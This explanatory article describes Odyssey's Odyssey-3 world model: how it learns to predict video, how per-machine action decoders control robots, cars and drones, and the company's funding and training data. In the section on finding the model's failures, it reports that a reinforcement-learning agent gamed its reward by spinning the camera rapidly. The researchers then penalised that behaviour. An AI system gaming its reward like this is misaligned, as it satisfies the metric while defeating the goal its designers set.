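# Odyssey-3: one world model adapted to control robots, cars and drones

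## What Odyssey-3 is and what was released

Odyssey-3 is an AI model that learns from video to predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action. Its developer, Odyssey, is a laboratory in Palo Alto, California, founded in 2023 by two veterans of the self-driving-car industry. Small networks added to the model turn what it has learned into controls for machines. Popa (2026), in *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base*, reported demonstrations with robot arms, humanoid robots, a car on real roads in India and drones flying indoors, and in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

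A *world model* takes the scene so far and an action, and predicts the next state of the scene. For example, it might predict what happens to a glass near the edge of a table when a hand nudges it from the left. A *policy* is the rule that maps what one sees to what one does next, and in a robot it is usually a neural network. An *embodiment* is a particular body with its own cameras and controls. A bare hand and a pair of kitchen tongs are different embodiments; the glass falls the same way for both, but picking it up takes different movements. *Demonstration data* pairs views with the controls used at the time, such as a film of a cook lifting glasses with tongs and a record of how far the cook squeezed in each frame. In *closed loop* operation, each action changes what the policy observes next. If the glass slides a little when the tongs touch it, the next movement has to start from the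 glass's new position.

Much of the difficulty of robotics comes from closed-loop control. A policy that reaches a centimetre too far to the left soon faces a situation that was not in any demonstration, and it still has to act.

Companies use the term "world model" loosely. In Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it* (July 2026), Odyssey's co-founder and chief technology officer, Jeff Hawke, used it to mean a learned model of transition dynamics, as David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber did in 2018. Such a model samples possible futures one step at a time, conditioned on the actions it receives. It represents p(next state | states so far, action), whereas a policy is π(action | observations). Hawke distinguished world models from "spatial intelligence", which captures the appearance and structure of a scene, and from "behavior models", which determine what a car or a robot should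 do. By this definition, Odyssey-3 cannot control a machine on its own, because something else has to choose the actions.

### One base model, a decoder for each machine

Gravity and friction work the same way whichever gripper a robot uses, so a network can learn about them once, from video of almost anything. The *base model* is this shared part of Odyssey-3, after training on video and before anyone adapts it to a particular machine. In *Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场*, 杨 (2026) called such a system a "foundation world model", meaning a general model that learns physics, dynamics and causality from a large body of visual observations and that others can build on.

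Ordinary video does not record how motor commands relate to what the camera sees, such as how far a particular gripper closes for a given signal or where the camera sits on the machine. Each machine therefore needs an *action decoder*, a small network that converts the base model's internal representation into that machine's controls. The decoder is trained on demonstration data from that machine, and one made for a robot arm does not work in a car. The claim that one model runs many machines means that they share a base model and that each needs little in addition to it.

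The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다*, described the adaptation as "few-shot", meaning that the model gets a small number of examples showing a machine's camera angles and the movements it can make. In work on language models, "few-shot" usually means a handful of examples in the prompt and no further training, but Odyssey's robot-arm tasks took tens of hours of demonstrations, Popa reported, and the driving policy took about 20 hours of data. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Odyssey-3 генерирует физику в реальном времени*, likewise described decoders and policies that engineers train separately on top of the model.

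Tens of hours is still not much training data. Oliver Cameron, Odyssey's other co-founder and its chief executive, pointed out that conventional self-driving systems can learn from hundreds of thousands of hours of driving and still fail in a situation they have never met, according to 송. The comparison makes Odyssey look somewhat better than it should, because it leaves out the video used to train the base model. Cameron wants to reduce the examples needed to one and eventually to none, so that the model could work out how to operate unfamiliar hardware, but Odyssey-3 has not yet reached that point.

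### Three places for the same network

Journalists have described the model's purpose differently. Popa led with the control of machines, while Darth Sahara wrote that Odyssey positions it mainly as a simulator for training robots. Both descriptions fit because the same network can either choose actions for a machine in the real world or simulate a world that responds to a robot's actions.

When Odyssey-3 is used as a foundation for policies, it receives a view of the real world from the machine's camera. The base model turns that view into an internal representation, from which a decoder produces the controls. Flexion, a company that makes humanoid robots, has built control policies on Odyssey-3. The model was also used this way in Grand Theft Auto V, where it acted as the player in a world generated by the game engine.

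When the model is used as a simulator, it generates the world, and a policy still in training supplies the actions. In driving, for example, the policy turns the wheel, the model generates what the camera would then see, and the policy learns from the outcome without risking a real car. The Next Web's *Odyssey took Nvidia’s money* (2026) gave the example of a robotics company that runs thousands of training scenarios in simulation instead of on a factory floor. This is a large part of the appeal for the investment firm Air Street, which has put money into Odyssey. Air Street Press' *Odyssey raises $310M Series B for world models* presented the technology as a way to produce experience that is otherwise scarce. The risk is that a policy trained in a generated world learns the model's mistakes as well as its physics.

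A person at a keyboard or a software agent can also supply the actions in the generated world. This is the use that the public can try, and Odyssey has also generated environments for training AI agents. Cameron compares a world model to muscle memory and a language model to deliberate reasoning, and he thinks the first could become the "ultimate RL environment" for the second, 송 reported. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.) A ball that bounces slightly wrong does little harm if the agent never has to leave the generated world, but the same error could ruin a robot's grasp. A convincing environment is therefore only weak evidence that the model makes a good simulator for robots, and weaker evidence still that it makes a good foundation for controlling them.

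### Release, versions and access

Popa reported that Odyssey launched Odyssey-3 and opened a research preview on 8 October 2026. 杨 and Darth Sahara had both written about the preview by 11 October. In December, Odyssey presented the model in Las Vegas at re:Invent, the annual cloud-computing conference of Amazon Web Services (AWS). 송 treated that presentation as the unveiling, although the preview had been open for about two months.

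Odyssey-3 has a standard version, which generates video at 832×480 pixels, and a Pro version, which generates it at 1280×720. 杨 described the standard version as a compromise between physical accuracy and the cost of generation, and Pro as the better predictor of physics. The version matters when reading Odyssey's results, because the company's headline score on a physics benchmark belongs to Pro. 송 gave a single figure for size of 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Cameron called this large for a world model but small beside the leading language models, which have trillions. He expects later versions to be considerably bigger.

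In the preview, the model generates an environment from a user's text description. The user can then move through it in the first or third person, steer the camera independently and introduce events, and the scene responds in real time. The model is an autoregressive diffusion transformer that generates the video piece by piece and takes in new commands as it goes. The preview does not involve a robot, so users can judge whether a crate topples convincingly, but they cannot test the claim that a decoder trained on top of the model can drive a car.

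Developers who want to call the model from their own programs have to request API access on Odyssey's developer portal. The company had not disclosed a commercial price when Darth Sahara wrote about the preview in October.

Odyssey said in December that in two months it had licensed the model to more than ten major companies in "physical AI", the industry's name for AI that operates machines, 송 reported. Those two months began roughly when the preview opened. The count is Odyssey's own, and it does not separate companies that have put the model into a product from those whose engineers are trying it out. Popa named only one outside user at the launch, Flexion.

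### The company and its backers

Both founders worked on self-driving cars before they turned to world models. Cameron had been an executive at Voyage and Cruise, and Hawke a founding engineer at Wayve. A driverless car has to predict what will happen next so that it can act in time, and The Next Web traced the founders' pitch to that problem. Cameron now says that the industry built its cars "completely wrong". As 송 reported, he objects to the standard design, in which separate models handle perception, prediction and planning, and people tune them to a narrow domain with hand-written rules. He argues that such cars sometimes stop in absurd situations. He would instead train one network on the world in general, and only then on driving. In June 2026 the company had about 55 employees in Palo Alto, London and Zurich.

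Odyssey-3 followed several models released in quick succession. *Introducing Odyssey-1* (Cameron, 2025) presented the first, a playable preview of a world model, in May 2025. *Introducing Odyssey-2* (Cameron, 2025) followed that October and described a model that changed the video immediately as a user typed. Odyssey-2 Pro was released with a developer API in January 2026, and *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here* (Cameron, 2026) compared this to OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model. Odyssey-2 Max, then the company's largest model, followed in April, and *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max* (Cameron, 2026) claimed a material gain in physical accuracy.

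The lab also worked on three side projects. Starchild-1 was meant to go beyond models that learn only from visual observation, according to Odyssey's *We’ve built a leading body of world model research*. Agora-1 lets several people or AI agents act in one shared simulation. In PROWL, a reinforcement-learning agent explores game environments to improve the world model. Odyssey's short descriptions of all these systems are about simulated scenes and ways to improve them, while physical machines became the main focus with Odyssey-3.

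On 17 June 2026, Odyssey announced a $310 million Series B at a valuation of $1.45 billion. It had previously raised roughly $27 million, according to The Next Web. Natural Capital led the round, according to Odyssey's release, Reuters and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the chipmaker AMD on its investment. The other named participants were Amazon, AMD's venture arm, Google's venture arm GV, EQT and In-Q-Tel. AWS became Odyssey's preferred cloud provider in a deal that includes Amazon's Trainium chips.

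Whether Nvidia took part is harder to settle. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) counted its investment arm among the backers, and so did The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup*. The Next Web reported the opposite and made Nvidia's absence its story, because Nvidia's venture arm had backed the company only four months earlier. (Odyssey had announced that investment, together with one from Samsung Next, on 12 February.)

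An earlier version of Odyssey's announcement probably explains the conflict. Cameron (2026), in *Our $325M Fundraise to Accelerate World Simulation*, dated 8 June, gave the total as $325 million and named Nvidia and a firm called Axiom as participants. The 17 June release names neither and gives a total of $310 million. In August Latham & Watkins described the round in almost the same words as Cameron's post, but with the lower sum and without the two names, which suggests that Odyssey had revised the post. The most likely explanation is that Odyssey expected Nvidia to join the round and then closed it without Nvidia. This is an inference, and Nvidia may have taken part without being named, since each list of investors ends with "and others".

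AMD, an investor in Odyssey, agreed in September to buy its competitor World Labs for $8.2 billion, Popa reported. World Labs, the start-up of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also builds world models.

In-Q-Tel is a venture fund with links to the CIA, and its investment fits the markets Odyssey has named. The June release listed defence alongside robotics, science, healthcare, education and gaming. Odyssey's home page, *We're pioneering world models, to go beyond language models*, lists "realistic simulated training scenarios for warfighters" among uses such as tutoring and fitness training. Soldiers would control the interactive environment in that use, which is very different from having a model steer a weapon. None of the October demonstrations was military, although armies also want drones that can fly through buildings.

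## How the base model learns to predict what happens next

Odyssey trains its base model on one task, predicting the next short stretch of video. Written out in full, the probability that the model learns is

p(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the scene at step t, aₜ is the action at that step, and p gives the probability of each possible next state. The answer is a probability because the past rarely settles the future. A glass on the edge of a table may fall or stay. To generate video, the model draws one possible next state, adds it to the history and predicts again. A chain of such predictions is a *rollout*.

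Cameron (2025), in *The Dawn of a World Simulator*, explained why such a simple task might teach a model physics. A language model that sees only "=" cannot guess what comes next, but after "2+3=" the answer is nearly certain, so learning arithmetic improves its predictions. He argued that video works the same way if the training clips are long enough to contain the relevant information. In his example, a person turns on a bath, leaves for several minutes and comes back. To predict what the person finds, a model needs some internal record of the water that kept rising out of view. Training only on five-second clips would not reward keeping such a record.

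### What Odyssey has published about the method

The press accounts of Odyssey-3 give few details of the method beyond the architecture, an autoregressive diffusion transformer. Darth Sahara added that each piece of video takes only a few generation steps. Cameron's announcement of Odyssey-2 Max is more detailed, giving the type of compression, the type of loss and the stages of training.

The equations come from *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Odyssey, University College London and the University of Basel. *PROWL* trains a world model of the video game Minecraft, starting from Wan2.1, a publicly released video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The model is about a tenth the size of Odyssey-3 and learned from a single game, but it is still the best available worked example of how Odyssey's researchers build such a system. The general method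 very probably carries over to Odyssey-3, though the particular numbers may not.

### One prediction, step by step

An encoder network first compresses the video into *latents*, much smaller arrays of numbers from which a matching network can rebuild the picture. A frame of 832×480 pixels contains about 1.2 million colour values, but most are redundant because neighbouring pixels and successive frames look alike. In the Minecraft model, one latent frame represents four frames of video, and the model predicts three latent frames at a time. This *chunk* covers 12 frames of video, or 0.6 seconds of play.

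Güzel and colleagues wrote the actions for each frame as short text and fed them through the channel that Wan2.1 normally uses for text prompts. Odyssey-2 Max instead takes actions as embeddings, lists of numbers that can represent almost any kind of input. Cameron wrote that the model takes a new embedding for every latent it generates, so that control stays precise.

The new chunk begins as random noise. The transformer processes the noise, the history and the action together, and estimates which way to change the noise to bring it closer to a plausible continuation. After a few rounds of these changes, the noise becomes a clean chunk of latents, which the second half of the compression network turns into pixels.

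Finally, the finished chunk joins the history. *Connected Self Forcing* writes this cycle in two lines, here slightly simplified:

x̂ᵢ = G(zᵢ; C₍<ᵢ₎, c)

Cᵢ = G_KV(x̂ᵢ; C₍<ᵢ₎, c)

This notation comes from *Connected Self Forcing* (2026), a paper on the same family of video generators. G is the network, zᵢ is the starting noise for chunk i, c is the text prompt, and C₍<ᵢ₎ is the cache for all earlier chunks. The cache holds intermediate results so the network does not have to reprocess the whole history each time. The first line generates the chunk. The second runs the finished chunk through the network again to store its results in the cache. From then on, the model uses its own output exactly as it would use real video.

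The history has a limited length. The Minecraft model has room for seven chunks, including the one it is generating, so it can use at most 3.6 seconds of the past. It would have lost the frames showing the running bath long before anybody came back. Odyssey-2 Max combines detailed local context with a longer global context, and Cameron wrote that its proprietary cache allows training on sequences up to 20 times longer than in earlier work.

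### The loss

For training, the researchers take a real clip, encode it, and mix a known amount of noise into the chunk that the model has to predict. They then measure how well the network can tell the noise from the picture. Güzel and colleagues used this loss, with the letters changed here and there for legibility:

uᵢ = (1 − σᵢ) yᵢ + σᵢ εᵢ

L = Σᵢ ‖ v(uᵢ, σᵢ, a) − (εᵢ − yᵢ) ‖²

- yᵢ is the clean latent for frame i, taken from real video.
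- εᵢ is random noise of the same shape, drawn from a normal distribution.
- σᵢ is the noise level, from 0 (a clean latent) to 1 (pure noise).
- uᵢ is the mixture that the network receives.
- a stands for the actions.
- v is the network's output, which depends on the parameters that training adjusts.
- εᵢ − yᵢ is the correct answer, called the velocity: the rate at which the mixture changes as the noise level rises.
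- ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences between the two, and Σᵢ adds up the result over the frames of the target chunk.

The history has no separate symbol because the transformer processes the earlier latents alongside the noisy ones. This training method is called flow matching, and Odyssey-2 Max uses it too.

For example, suppose a latent is a single number with a clean value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and the noise level is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.2 and the correct velocity is −1.2. Subtracting the noise level times the velocity from the mixture recovers the clean value: 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8. *Solaris* (2026), which presents a multiplayer world model of Minecraft, gives the same formula for getting a clean estimate from any noise level.

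Generation takes many steps because the correct velocity is no longer available and the model has to estimate it. Training with a squared-error loss teaches the model to predict the average of all the answers that fit the input. If a glass might tip to the left or to the right, the best single guess from pure noise is a blur of both. A diffusion model therefore moves a little way towards the blur and estimates again. The picture now matches one outcome slightly better than the other, which makes that outcome more likely, and over many steps the model settles on one.

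### Why the order of time matters

Most video generators produce a whole clip at once, so every frame can influence every other. This helps coherence, since the beginning can fit the ending, but it rules out interaction. As Cameron pointed out about Sora, Veo and similar generators, the future frames would have to depend on actions the user has not yet taken.

A world model has to be *causal*, meaning that each prediction uses only earlier states and actions. As a result, it cannot go back and correct a frame that the user has already seen. Models that work in chunks are causal only from one chunk to the next, because the frames inside a chunk are generated together. If someone presses a key just after a 0.6-second chunk has begun, the command has no effect until the next chunk. Shorter chunks allow faster reactions, and Cameron wrote of Odyssey-1 that the interval could be as short as a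 single frame.

"Causal" here refers only to the order of time, not to cause and effect. Cameron expects world models to predict what happens when somebody intervenes, for example by turning a knob, and time order alone does not guarantee that. Drivers brake because there is something in front of them, so braking and obstacles appear together in recordings of human driving. A model could learn from this to draw an obstacle whenever the brake goes on. It would predict the recordings well but be wrong about what braking does on an empty road. Güzel and colleagues warn of a similar failure, in which the video looks plausible but does not respond correctly to actions.

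### Fewer steps for a quick response

Odyssey-1 could stream a new frame every 40 milliseconds. If a model needed 50 denoising steps per frame, it would have 0.8 milliseconds for each, which is hopeless for a large network. With four steps it would have ten. (These step counts are only examples; Odyssey speaks of "a small number" for Odyssey-2 Max.)

Simply skipping steps would bring the blur back, so Odyssey instead uses *distillation*, in which a fast student network learns to reproduce the results of a slower teacher. In one common version, distribution matching distillation, the student learns to produce videos that are statistically like the teacher's as a group, without having to copy particular ones. The teacher is often a model that generates whole clips, although *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) proposes a way to do without one. Cameron confirmed that Odyssey distilled Odyssey-2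 Max but did not say which version of distillation it used. Darth Sahara reported that Odyssey-3 uses few steps per chunk, which makes it likely that it was distilled too.

### Drift

Because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, mistakes accumulate. Suppose that a model misplaces a sliding cup by one millimetre in every chunk, and that each chunk also multiplies the error it inherits by some factor r. The error after each step is then r times the old error plus one millimetre. With chunks of 0.6 seconds, this gives:

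| Factor r | After 6 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 8.8 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 20 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 57 mm | 1,164 mm |

At r = 1.1, the cup is more than a metre out of place after half a minute. Halving the new error in each chunk would still leave it 58 centimetres off, whereas lowering r to 1.0 instead would reduce the error to 5 centimetres. Over a long rollout, how well a model handles a slightly wrong history therefore matters more than how accurately it predicts from a perfect history.

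Real models tend towards the bottom row because their errors compound, as Cameron explained when he introduced Odyssey-1. A language model's bad choice is still a word, but a video model can produce a picture slightly unlike any in its training data. It predicts worse from that picture, so the next one is even less like the training data. Odyssey limited this in Odyssey-1 by training the model further on densely filmed video of a small set of places. The model then ran stably for five minutes or more, but it lost some of its generality. That trade-off would make little sense for a base model meant to work both in kitchens and on Indian roads.

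Some differences between a prediction and reality are harmless. If a real glass fell to the left and the generated one falls to the right, the model may simply have predicted a different possible future. Drift occurs when the prediction gradually becomes implausible, as colours shift, objects melt or the water in a bath disappears.

### Training on imperfect histories

The traditional way to train such models, called Teacher Forcing, always supplies a history of real video, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes until someone uses it. *Diffusion Forcing*, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, lets each frame have its own noise level. Güzel and colleagues used it for the Minecraft model, adding a little noise to the history and much more to the target chunk, so that the model learns to continue from an imperfect history. But random noise only roughly resembles the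 model's own mistakes, such as a melted cup. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), which compares these methods, says that Diffusion Forcing only partly closes the gap between training and use.

*Self Forcing* (Xun Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate a whole sequence during training, each chunk from its own earlier chunks, and scores the sequence with a distribution-matching loss. The model therefore makes the mistakes in training that it would make in use, and the loss can correct them.

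Self Forcing takes a lot of time and memory, because the model has to generate chunks one after another and the computer has to store each calculation in order to learn from it. *Solaris* describes how the original method limits memory use. It stops the denoising at a randomly chosen level and scores the clean estimate from there, so memory use stays constant however many steps the model takes. Another way to reduce the demands of training is to treat the history as fixed. As *Connected Self Forcing* explains, a bad result in chunk 20 then changes only how the model generates chunk 20, even if the problem began in chunk 5. Odyssey says that it trained Odyssey-2 Max on long sequences "with full backpropagation". If that includes the links between chunks, later errors could correct earlier predictions, which would improve stability.

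Several successors appeared in 2026. Causal Forcing changes how the fast model starts its training, and *Mix Forcing* (2026) addresses an earlier stage, the pretraining of interactive world models. *Trajectory Forcing* notes that colour shifts and blurring persist even in models that train on their own output, so the mismatch between training and use cannot be the whole explanation. It suggests that part of the cause may be that these methods keep only the finished version of each chunk and discard the steps that led to it.

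### Odyssey's three stages

Cameron described three stages of training for Odyssey-2 Max. In the first, the model learned general visual dynamics from a very large amount of video. In the second, it learned to respond to actions and task-specific signals. In the third, it learned to stay stable over long rollouts, where small errors at each step would otherwise build up.

This order makes sense because video without recorded actions is plentiful and can teach the model how things fall and roll. The scarcer recordings with actions then only have to teach it what the controls do. The third stage has the same purpose as Self Forcing, but the announcement does not name a method, so it is unknown whether Odyssey used Self Forcing, a variant or a method of its own.

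Neither Darth Sahara nor 杨 links the stages to Odyssey-3. A similar sequence is a reasonable guess, because the new model has the same architecture and needs the same three abilities.

### Looking for the model's failures

Stable rollouts do not help much in situations the model was not trained on. Recordings of people playing a game show mostly ordinary, successful play, with few of the unusual moments when predictions are most likely to fail. Güzel and colleagues therefore trained a second network, an agent that plays Minecraft, to find those moments. As the agent plays, the world model predicts the results of its actions. The researchers compare these predictions with the real game and reward the agent for large errors. They then retrain the world model on an equal mixture of the failures and ordinary recordings, and repeat the search.

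The agent soon learned to cheat. Hawke said it would "sit on the spot, spin the camera around at very high speed", according to Air Street Press. Fast spinning is hard to predict, but learning to predict it does little to improve a world model. The researchers then penalised the agent for straying too far from the behaviour of an agent trained to play like a person. With a weak penalty, it still moved the camera about twice as fast as the better-behaved versions.

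The retrained model predicted better than the original in all four of the paper's tests, which covered three unfamiliar Minecraft tasks, failures found by other agents, new combinations of actions and 10.8-second rollouts. It also beat a model given the same amount of extra training with an agent that was not looking for failures, which shows that the choice of data helped and not just the additional computing. However, the researchers used different settings of the method for different tests, so the results do not show that one version wins everywhere. The researchers can also check every Minecraft prediction by running the real game with the same actions, whereas each check with a physical robot takes time and may break objects.

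### What the model learned from

The press accounts of Odyssey-3 describe four kinds of training data. Darth Sahara listed internet video with annotations of events, recordings with timestamped keyboard and mouse input, and simulations of rigid objects interacting. 송 listed internet video, simulation, and licensed footage of people at work. Neither gave the proportions.

Each source makes up for a weakness in another. Internet video offers variety, and the annotations presumably help the model connect a described event, such as a shelf collapsing, with what it looks like. The keyboard and mouse recordings show which input came before each change on the screen. This makes them well suited to teaching the model to respond to actions, though the actions are those of computer users.

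The use of simulations is more surprising, because Cameron's 2025 essay presented world models as an alternative to hand-made simulators, whose rules work only in a narrow domain. He noted that a rigid-body physics engine is no use for weather. Odyssey-3 still learned partly from simulations of rigid bodies, which normally come from such engines. Using a simulator for what it does well is consistent with his argument, since it can produce any number of collisions with precisely known conditions, which internet video cannot. But some of the model's physics may come from rules that people wrote, including the simplifications in them.

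Cameras worn by people at work show the hands, the object and the result from close up, whereas most internet video is shot from a distance, with hands small or out of view. This footage does not record motor commands, so it mainly helps the base model learn how objects behave when someone handles them.

### Scraped video and filmed workers

According to 송, Cameron said that early models in this field learned from video scraped from the internet, and that this practice is now the subject of lawsuits. *ai is learning to build reality*, an undated overview from the venture capital firm a16z, also called the copyright status of web-scale training video a "murky gray area". Cameron was speaking about the field in general, so the remark does not show whether anyone has sued Odyssey or how the company obtained the internet video it uses.

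The legal risk has helped create a new trade. Over the past year or so, companies have begun to supply data for physical AI by fitting workers with cameras and recording their tasks from a first-person view. Odyssey licenses such footage, though Cameron conceded that the arrangement "sounds dystopian".

A licence determines who may use the recording, but not whether the workers could refuse to wear the camera, what they earn from the footage, or how colleagues and customers who walk into the frame are treated. The workers may also be helping to train machines to do their jobs. Cameron said that data suppliers have to follow copyright rules, but copyright protects the owner of the footage, who may not be the person wearing the camera.

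### Size and scale

Odyssey-3 has 14 billion parameters, a typical size among its competitors. Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5 has a version of the same size. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model for robot control, and Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) presents a 19-billion-parameter model that handles text, images, video and robot actions together. Cameron's comparison with language models, which have trillions of parameters, implies that world models are about two orders of magnitude smaller. A model a hundred times the size of Odyssey-3 would have 1.4 trillion parameters.

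The founders take this gap as a sign of how much improvement is still to come. Air Street Press reported that Hawke places world models in "the GPT-2 era" and said that going from one billion to fifteen billion parameters raises benchmark scores. Odyssey's most detailed evidence comes from the move from Odyssey-2 Pro to Odyssey-2 Max. Max had three times the parameters and ten times the training compute, and it scored 58.52 on the physics part of VBench 2, a test of generated video, up from Pro's 49.67.

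That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Odyssey increased the data as well as the size and the compute, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped. Cameron also wrote that motion smoothness and the consistency of subjects and backgrounds improved in a similar way, but the table in the same announcement shows all three falling slightly. Background consistency, for example, fell from 95.84 to 94.08. Larger models may well predict physics better, but two models from one company are too few to extrapolate to a trillion parameters.

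Odyssey-3 may not be larger than its predecessor. If Hawke's figure of fifteen billion parameters referred to Odyssey-2 Max, the two models are about the same size, and the new model's progress must have come from better data and training. Odyssey trained Odyssey-2 Max on several hundred Nvidia B200 chips, but switched to Amazon's Trainium 3 for Odyssey-3. According to 송, Odyssey and AWS say they kept the Trainium chips more than 85% busy in the most demanding part of the work and got 3.5 times the performance per dollar.

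The need to run in real time also limits the size of a world model. A language model can pause before it answers, but an interactive world model has to run its whole network several times for every chunk without falling behind. Odyssey planned Odyssey-2 Max around this limit from the start, using estimates of what the target chips could do in real time. With a hundred times as many parameters, each denoising step would take roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic, unless only part of the network ran each time. To catch up with language models in size, Odyssey will need more video, as well as faster chips or more efficient ways to run the network.

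## How an action decoder turns predictions into controls

The base model produces video, but a robot arm needs numbers, such as an angle for each joint and a width for the gripper. Odyssey trains an action decoder for each machine to produce those numbers. Launch coverage only outlined the method. Nvidia has described a similar system, Cosmos 3, in far more detail, and many of the steps are standard practice in robot learning.

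### Adding a new machine

First, somebody has to record demonstration data, often by guiding the arm through a task by remote control. Thirty hours at 10 frames a second gives 30 × 3,600 × 10 = 1.08 million image-action pairs.

That is less data than it sounds, because neighbouring pairs are a tenth of a second apart and almost identical. DROID, a public collection of recordings from one type of robot arm, contains 76,000 attempts in 350 hours, according to Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026). That is about 17 seconds per attempt. At the same rate, 30 hours would hold about 6,500 attempts, and if they all took place at one table, the decoder would train on much the same scene each time.

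The engineers then run the images through the base model, from which they need only the internal representation, the long list of numbers the network computes on the way to a prediction. To predict where a cup will slide, the network has to encode in some form where the cup is and how it is moving, and a decoder can use the same information to compute where the arm should reach. Nvidia's policy for the DROID arm also receives the arm's current joint positions and a written instruction. Nvidia tiles the images from three cameras into a single picture, with the wrist view above the two outside views.

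Next comes *imitation learning*: training adjusts the decoder until it reproduces the recorded controls. In the simplest form, the loss is

hᵢ = B(oᵢ)

L(φ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ D_φ(hᵢ) − aᵢ ‖²

- oᵢ is what the machine observed at moment i, including any instruction.
- B is the base model, and hᵢ is its internal representation.
- D_φ is the decoder, and φ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
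- aᵢ is the set of controls that the person gave.
- N is the number of pairs.

If the person closed the gripper to 0.80 of its range and the decoder outputs 0.65, that control adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the sum. Engineers usually scale all the controls to similar ranges first. Otherwise a five-degree error in a joint would count for far more than any error in a gripper whose values run from 0 to 1.

Squared error causes the same problem for actions as for video. If half the demonstrated paths go left of a bottle and half go right, their average hits the bottle. Cosmos 3 avoids this by generating actions the way it generates video, removing noise over several steps, so it can produce a path on one side.

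Finally, the decoder controls the machine in a closed loop. Most current policies predict a short sequence of actions, also called a chunk, and use new observations only when it ends. Nvidia's policy predicts 32 actions and executes them at 15 per second, so each chunk lasts 2.1 seconds. If a glass slides half a second into the chunk, the arm continues the old sequence for another 1.6 seconds. Shorter chunks would let it react sooner, but the network would have to run more often.

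At this stage the policy can also reach situations that were not in the demonstrations. If the arm had a 1% chance in each chunk of entering a state it cannot recover from, it would fail about a quarter of the time on a one-minute task, which takes about 28 chunks. These failures would be hard to predict from the low error on the recordings.

### Frozen or fine-tuned

Training with the loss above changes only the decoder and leaves the base model frozen. Odyssey could instead fine-tune the base model as well, so that its internal representation adapts to the new machine. Neither Popa nor 송 reported which of these Odyssey does. Darth Sahara describes decoders trained separately on top of the model, which fits a frozen base better but does not rule out fine-tuning.

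Whether Odyssey freezes the base model or fine-tunes it for each kind of machine affects what "one model for many machines" means. At two bytes per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes. If the base is frozen, ten kinds of machine could share one copy, each adding a small decoder. If Odyssey fine-tunes the whole base for each kind, the result is ten different networks that take up 280 gigabytes in all, though they share a starting point.

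Freezing the base model also limits what the decoder can use. If the internal representation omits a two-millimetre gap between a plug and a socket because the gap hardly affects the video, no decoder can recover it. Nvidia appears to have chosen fine-tuning. It started from a trained Cosmos 3 model, added new action layers and gave them a learning rate five times higher than the rest, which implies that the rest kept learning too.

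### What an arm, a car and a drone can share

Cosmos 3 describes the actions of different bodies with the same two building blocks, a movement through space and the state of a hand or gripper. The movement takes nine numbers, three for the change in position and six for the rotation. Three numbers would be enough for a rotation, but neural networks learn more easily from six.

| Body | What the action describes | Numbers per step |
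|---|---|---|
| Car | Movement of the car | 9 |
| One robot arm | Movement of the gripper, and how far it is open | 10 |
| Two robot arms | The same for each arm | 20 |
| Humanoid robot | Movement of the head and both hands, and two gripper openings | 29 |
| Person filmed from the head | Movement of the head and both wrists, and the positions of ten fingertips | 57 |

The table doesn't include a drone, but nine numbers could describe a drone's flight path as well as a car's route. The machines need different commands to follow those paths: a car takes a steering angle, an accelerator and a brake, while a typical quadcopter takes a total thrust and three rates of rotation. Nine numbers can also describe a movement that the machine can't make, such as an ordinary car sliding sideways into a parking space. Some part of the system therefore has to learn, or have built in, what each machine can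 do.

Cosmos 3 handles the differences with a separate pair of small conversions for each body k:

z = W_in⁽ᵏ⁾ x + b_in⁽ᵏ⁾

x = W_out⁽ᵏ⁾ z + b_out⁽ᵏ⁾

x is the action in the body's own format, z is the shared network's internal vector for that action, and each W and b is a table of learned numbers. The first line converts the action into the internal vector, and the second converts the internal vector back into an action. If the internal vector had 4,096 entries, the output conversion for a robot arm would need about 41,000 parameters, while the shared network has billions.

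The shared network can learn how scenes change, such as how the room shifts right in the image when a camera moves left, but the meaning of a control must come from the machine's own data. A value of 0.5 might half close a gripper or half open a throttle. Timing also differs between machines. In 0.2 seconds, a car at 15 metres a second travels three metres, while an arm at 20 centimetres a second travels four centimetres. Even moving a camera matters, because the arm must then reach differently for the same picture.

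### Vision-language-action models

The best-known alternative is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. That training teaches it to connect words with objects, so it can find "the screwdriver" on a crowded table. But captioned pictures contain much less information about how a screwdriver rolls.

Some VLAs produce actions much as a language model produces words. They divide the range of each control into bins and output a bin number. If a joint turns through 340 degrees and has 256 bins, each bin covers 1.3 degrees. On an arm 80 centimetres long, a change of one bin moves the gripper almost two centimetres, which is too coarse for plugging anything in. Other VLAs compress a whole chunk of actions into a few tokens, or generate continuous values by removing noise. π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, uses the last method and predicts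 one second of motion at a time.

### World-action models

A *world-action model* generates future video and the actions that go with it together. During training, Cosmos 3 gets recordings that contain both, and Nvidia changes which part it hides under noise:

- With clean actions and noisy video, the model learns to predict what an action will do.
- With clean video and noisy actions, it learns to work out which action caused a change.
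- With noise on both, it learns to choose an action and predict the result. This is how it works as a policy.

For example, if a gripper moves towards a cup and the cup then rises, the first task is to predict the rise, the second is to infer that the gripper closed, and the third is to generate both. Video and actions influence each other throughout the denoising, so a video in which the cup rises makes actions that grip it more likely. The robot needs only the actions, so Nvidia skips turning the video latents into visible pictures, although the model still has to generate the latents.

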